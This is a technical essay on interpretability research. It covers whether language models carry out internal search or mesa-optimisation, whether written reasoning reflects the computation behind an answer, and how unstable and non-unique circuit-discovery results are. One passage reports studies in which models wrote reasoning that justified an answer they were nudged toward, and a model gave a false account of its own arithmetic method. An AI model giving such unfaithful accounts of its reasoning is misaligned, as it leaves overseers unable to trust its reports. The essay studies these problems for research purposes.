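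Accuracy doesn't settle whether the models use an algorithm. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the sums and Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2%. That many errors would be surprising from an exact algorithm, but not from a noisy one. On any of these accounts, the model combines evidence about the answer and doesn't search for it. Arithmetic is useful here mainly as a warning, because two teams studied these same models and one described their ability to add as an algorithm, while the other said there was no algorithm.

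### Search in written reasoning

All these experiments concern what a model computes before it writes a word. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering, can use that text to write down a candidate, evaluate it, reject it and go back to an earlier step. Because the model runs a separate pass for each token, the depth limit on a single pass matters much less.

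Asked whether the driver should go by the mill or the bridge, a reasoning model could write that the mill route takes 2 + 7 = 9 minutes, the bridge route takes 4 + 3 = 7, and the bridge is therefore quicker. This is search, since the text contains two candidates, a score for each and a choice based on the scores. But each forward pass might only copy a number, add two numbers or pick the smaller one. A researcher could understand every circuit behind these steps and find no optimiser among them, because the search exists only in the sequence of passes and the text that connects them.

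A mesa-optimiser's search has to be internal, so whether a reasoning model is one depends on whether the text it writes counts as part of the system. If the text counts, the model fits the definition more easily than most of the networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. It also comes closer to general-purpose search, because a user can change its goal by asking, for example, for the route with the fewest hills.

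This only works if the written steps determine the answer, and sometimes they don't. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it, and a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in newer reasoning models. Maar and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning, in which the model selects an answer first and writes towards it, much as Claude wrote towards "rabbit". In such cases, the text can look like a search even though it justifies an answer the model had already selected.

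Models can also describe their own methods wrongly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but their graph showed the two parallel pathways. A model's plausible account of a method is therefore poor evidence that it used that method. Claude gave this explanation after answering, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is unfaithful.

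Researchers can test the written steps more directly by editing them, just as they could edit travel times stored in a network's neurons. If they shorten the mill's written time to 5 minutes and the model still chooses the bridge, it probably based the choice on something else, perhaps the original map. Even if the edit did change the choice, it would not show how the model generates its candidates or decides when to abandon one.

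Much less is known about the components inside the model that carry out these steps. The position paper *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) argues that few studies have examined the algorithms language models use, and that findings about individual components remain fragmented. It proposes building a library of basic operations and studying how models combine them, both across layers and across the text they generate. It recommends starting with tasks such as finding a route through a graph, where researchers can compare a model's steps with known methods such as breadth-first search, which explores all the nearby places before more distant ones. A model might also have learned to guess the results of familiar searches directly, in which case its written steps might contribute little to its answer.

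Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism within a single forward pass that written reasoning might also need. When Claude evaluates (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but other features detect that the calculation isn't finished and help the model use 9 as an intermediate result. A model that searches in text would similarly have to distinguish a candidate from a final answer, but nobody has shown that it uses the same features to do so.

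Training may also affect how much a model plans within each forward pass. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for a later word still receives the correct text up to that point, so it is penalised little for poor planning. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from what it has already written, which they suggest could create more pressure to plan. If so, reasoning models may plan more within each pass as well as searching in text, and results from models trained mainly to predict text could underestimate how much reasoning models plan.

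Tracing a search across many passes also requires a different starting point. Researchers usually trace an attribution graph backwards from one output token, such as "rabbit", but a decision to reject a candidate may not correspond to any particular word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request. Researchers could try the same with a decision to backtrack, and check whether the features that contribute to it respond to the candidate's score or only to phrases that often precede backtracking.

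## How far circuit analysis can identify a unique mechanism

Two teams examined the same language models and disagreed about whether the models use an algorithm to add. One team may be wrong, but the evidence could also fit both descriptions. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it. The similar question in circuit analysis is whether only one explanation of a network can pass researchers' tests.

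### How researchers find and judge a circuit

Researchers start by choosing a behaviour and prompts that show it. They usually pair each prompt with a corrupted version, such as an IOI sentence with different names. They also choose a metric, such as how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one, and decide which parts of the network to treat as separate components.

They then score each connection, or edge, between components by how much patching it with its value from the corrupted prompt changes the metric. Doing this for every edge and prompt is slow, so many studies use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the change from the slope of the metric:

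score ≈ (corrupted value − normal value) × slope at the normal value

This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the metric equals an edge's value up to 1 and then stays flat, and the edge carries 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true score is −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP-IG, one of the methods Li and Subramani used, averages the slope between the two values. The slope is 1 for a third of that range and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in the edge's value, −3, gives the correct score of −1.

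Researchers usually average each edge's score over all prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. Another method, ACDC, goes through the edges and removes each one that hardly affects the output. If two edges can perform the same function, the order in which ACDC tests them may determine which one it keeps.

Finally, researchers test the circuit. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else, and *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit. *Faithfulness* usually means how closely the circuit's outputs match the full model's. The result depends on what they ablate. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of its edges is in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit can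 therefore pass a sufficiency test because of connections that aren't part of it.

### Two circuits for one Boolean function

Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose a network receives *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and has four hidden neurons, P, Q, R and S. It outputs "true" if P + Q + 3R − 2S is more than 0.5.

| *a*, *b* | P = ReLU(*a* − *b*) | Q = ReLU(*b* − *a*) | R = *a* + *b* | S = ReLU(2*a* + 2*b* − 1) | Total |
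|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If you keep only P and Q, the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every answer is still correct. This circuit computes "*a* but not *b*" or "*b* but not *a*". If you keep only R and S, the totals are the same, but this circuit computes "at least one, but not both". Both circuits are perfectly sufficient, although they share no neurons and use different algorithms.

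Requiring a circuit to be necessary as well as sufficient still doesn't identify a unique one. Removing either P and Q or R and S changes nothing, because the other pair can do the job alone. The smallest circuits that pass both tests are {P, R, S} and {Q, R, S}, and neither completely describes the network. Each works by itself, and removing either leaves a single neuron that gives the wrong output for at least one input.

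A single circuit can also have several interpretations. In the circuit made of R and S, R can be read as detecting "at least one" (any value above 0) and S as detecting "both" (the value 3), or R as detecting "both" (the value 2) and S as detecting "at least one". Both readings fit all four rows, but an intervention can distinguish them. If you run the circuit on (1, 0) but give R the value 2 from (1, 1), the total is 6 − 2 = 4, so the circuit outputs "true". This matches the first reading. Under the second, the output would be "false", because an R value of 2 would mean that both inputs are true.

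### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that trained networks have the same problem. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations.

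They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for neurons that implement it. They tested each match by swapping in values from another input, as in the test of R above, and checking whether the network and the algorithm always gave the same output. Both algorithms they tried for XOR passed, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to groups of neurons, so interventions can rule out some explanations and still leave many.

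The number of valid explanations grew with network size. When the team increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

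These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Many of the explanations may also differ only slightly, for example by one neuron. But in these experiments, choosing by simplicity still didn't identify a single explanation.

### How much circuits vary in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat their search and check whether the result changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exact patching scores for every edge in GPT-2 Small. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's scores was often about half their mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster approximation, it often exceeded the mean. An edge's importance therefore depends on the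 prompt, and EAP adds noise of its own.

They then created 100 new datasets for each task by randomly resampling the original prompts, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Across three models and three tasks, the overlap averaged only 0.56, compared with 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead.

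Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. On the task of completing a range of years, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the same small Llama model. The circuits shared only three of their 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so there was no reason to prefer either on accuracy. On IOI, every circuit from this model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts, so the variation there is weak evidence about circuits that work.

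Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from a lack of identifiability. More prompts or better estimates might make circuits more stable, but no amount of data would single out one circuit in the XOR example. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8.

### Whether different circuits compute the same thing

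If the circuits vary but all compute the same thing, the variation may be harmless. Two 2026 studies reach opposite conclusions about this.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task and method fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompts were. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. It extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using four bands of word frequency and a mixed control. Depending on the model, the average overlap was 0.385 to 0.795 between circuits from the same band and slightly lower, 0.366 to 0.763, between circuits from different bands.

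The extra edges were not specialised, so they don't show that the models process rare and common words differently. Adding the edges found in only one band to those common to all conditions improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

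The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The study's explanation is that the circuits for rarer words are larger.

It also replaced the model's internal state at the last token with the state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the inserted state at least 94% of the time, about as often as for swaps within a band. But the swaps took place late in the network, for example at layer 23 of 24. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the result shows that it stores answers for rare and common words in the same format, but not that it computes them in the same way.

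The study's best safeguard is a test on networks that use two mechanisms. The study trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised word after another. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, though it might miss a subtle one.

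In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) kept the model and task fixed, using GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), and varied seven analysis choices: the edge-scoring method, the type of ablation, the way of corrupting prompts, the metric, the circuit-size threshold, the version of the prompts, and the random seed for selecting them. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median pair of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.04.

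Mahale also converted each circuit into a short description of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The most common description located the behaviour in many early-layer components, and the next most common located it in a few late-layer components. The descriptions differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. Using the same metric throughout reduced this to 59%. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still differed when Mahale considered only which layers they were in.

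To check whether the circuits were equivalent despite these differences, Mahale compared which prompts they got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but some agreement is inevitable. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

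The agreement score equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, which Mahale takes as evidence that they are not interchangeable.

Mahale's results don't refute the Pythia results. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, and circuits that small were right about half the time, so many of them probably don't capture the mechanism. Larger circuits reached 95% accuracy and agreed on up to 92% of prompts, though kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, stayed below 0.05. At that level of accuracy, kappa depends on a small number of errors, which may come from the ablation rather than from how the full model works.

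A similar calculation weakens one argument on the other side. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that pairs of circuits in the four larger models were both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases. But circuits in those models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so they would agree in about 79% to 92% of cases even if their errors were unrelated. Kappa might therefore be close to zero there too.

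Much of the disagreement is therefore about what it means for circuits to be functionally the same. The Pythia circuits mostly work across conditions, while Mahale requires circuits to make the same errors. Neither standard is enough to establish whether two circuits use the same mechanism, because networks can be equally accurate with different algorithms, as the Clock and Pizza networks were, and two incomplete copies of one mechanism can make different errors. A useful next step would be to test whether the edges shared by most of Mahale's more accurate circuits are enough to perform the task.

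### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applied the exhaustive approach to pretrained models by studying groups of just 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question that asked only for the main character, and the models answered "Simba". The same procedure changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while patching 12 random neurons never changed it.

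The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the threshold for "less sure" after seeing some of the data.

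These results show several ways to change an answer, but they don't show that the model has several complete mechanisms for producing it. A model that gives "Scar" only a slightly higher probability than another answer may switch after any of several small changes. Yavuz also altered activations only at the last token and did not trace the connections between neurons.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows a weakness in standard controls. In a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their activations on questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because these neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model's preference depended on these neurons,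 but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the components that reappear reliably. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run any chosen discovery method on many random subsets of the examples. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and as outside it if it is absent from more than that share. They make no decision about the remaining components and leave them out of the circuit.

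A theorem then guarantees that these decisions would stay the same after up to *r* changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example:

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log(*p*), rounded down

Here *p* is the probability of deleting each example when forming a subset. With their usual settings for images, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Raising *p* to 0.9 extends the guarantee to five changes but leaves the discovery method with a tenth of the data. The shares are estimates from 1,000 random subsets, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

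On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one and was still fully accurate. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits in one classifier were right 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. But a circuit that is right more often than the full network must sometimes give a different answer from it, so it can't be fully faithful to the network. The test also used each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit could score well by favouring that class too readily.

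The guarantee covers changes to the data but not changes to the method. In the XOR example, a method that always selected P over Q would find {P, R, S}, one that always selected Q would find {Q, R, S}, and both circuits could be certified. Anani and colleagues contrast their approach with one by Hadad and colleagues, which verifies that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. That work has so far covered only small models, and it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is unique either.

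### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If one algorithm can have many circuits, comparing two circuits may be a mistake. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing families of implementations instead. Sun and Toneva alter parts of a network outside its circuit, which should produce variants that use the same algorithm. They then check whether the network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of a second network, and swap the two networks to repeat the test.

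If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, and the score is then 1. The score falls to 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant. If both are closer to their own variants 60% of the time, the score is 1 − |0.6 + 0.6 − 1| = 0.8.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm scored highly. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

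They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This matches earlier studies that found different IOI circuits in the two families, but those studies relied on the kind of circuit analysis whose reliability is in question. The families also differ in design and training data, which could make their representations less similar even if the models used the same algorithm.

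The theory behind the method gives an upper limit on how different two algorithms can be:

difference between algorithms ≤ spread₁ + spread₂ + difference between representations + error terms

Each "spread" is the largest difference between two implementations of the same algorithm. An algorithm described vaguely, such as "compare the options", has many very different implementations, so its spread is large and the limit is almost uninformative. A companion result shows that if two models' representations differ enough, the models use different algorithms. Both results assume that the models give similar outputs and that simple linear maps can relate their representations.

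This assumption makes the method closer to a test of strong than weak universality. As with the nearest-neighbour measure, two Clock networks with different frequencies would probably score close to zero, because no linear map turns one circle into the other. Using the method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so some of the uncertainty in circuit discovery carries over to its results.

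### What a test for an internal optimiser would need

Two different circuits may be incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism. As with sparse autoencoders, researchers therefore need to know how much the results of repeated searches of one network differ before they compare two networks.

Matching circuits can mislead too, because two research groups that use the same scoring method, metric and corrupted prompts may find the same edges and miss the same backup components. The shared edges may also carry different information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, in which attention heads kept their general roles in IOI but carried different signals depending on the sentence's wording.

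Researchers don't always need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that for some purposes an explanation only needs to predict a network's behaviour correctly or help people control it. To decide whether a network is an optimiser, researchers only need all the explanations that pass their tests to give the same answer to that question. Every circuit in the XOR example detects patterns and none compares options, so researchers don't need to know which one is right for this purpose. But if two explanations of the route-finding network passed the tests, one in which it compares travel times and one in which it recalls the best turning for each type of map, researchers still wouldn't know whether the network is an optimiser.

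To test whether their methods can tell these cases apart, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. They could build two networks that give the same answers on a set of maps, one by comparing routes and the other by recalling the best turning. Analysts who didn't know which was which would then try to identify the one that searches. Repeating this with many pairs would show how often analysts using these methods miss a search or report one that isn't there.

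Researchers know a hand-written network's mechanism for certain, but it may be tidier than a trained network's. They should therefore also use trained networks whose mechanisms they have confirmed by separate experiments. The Sokoban network is useful because researchers know much of how its weights build a plan, though they still disagree about whether it has an explicit objective.

Before experimenting on an unfamiliar network, analysts should state which activations they think represent the candidates and their scores, and predict how altering a score will change the network's choice. They should replace scores with those from other problems instead of zeros, since zeroing can disrupt a network without revealing what the neurons represent. They should ablate possible backup routes together, and repeat the analysis with different prompts, metrics and discovery methods. If the evidence for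 search appears under only one combination of these, it may be an artefact of the analysis.

A failure to find search would be informative only if the same methods had found it in networks of similar size and design that were known to use it. The control networks in these studies copied, recalled, sorted, counted or computed logic gates. None of them contained a search procedure, so they don't show whether current methods would recognise one.
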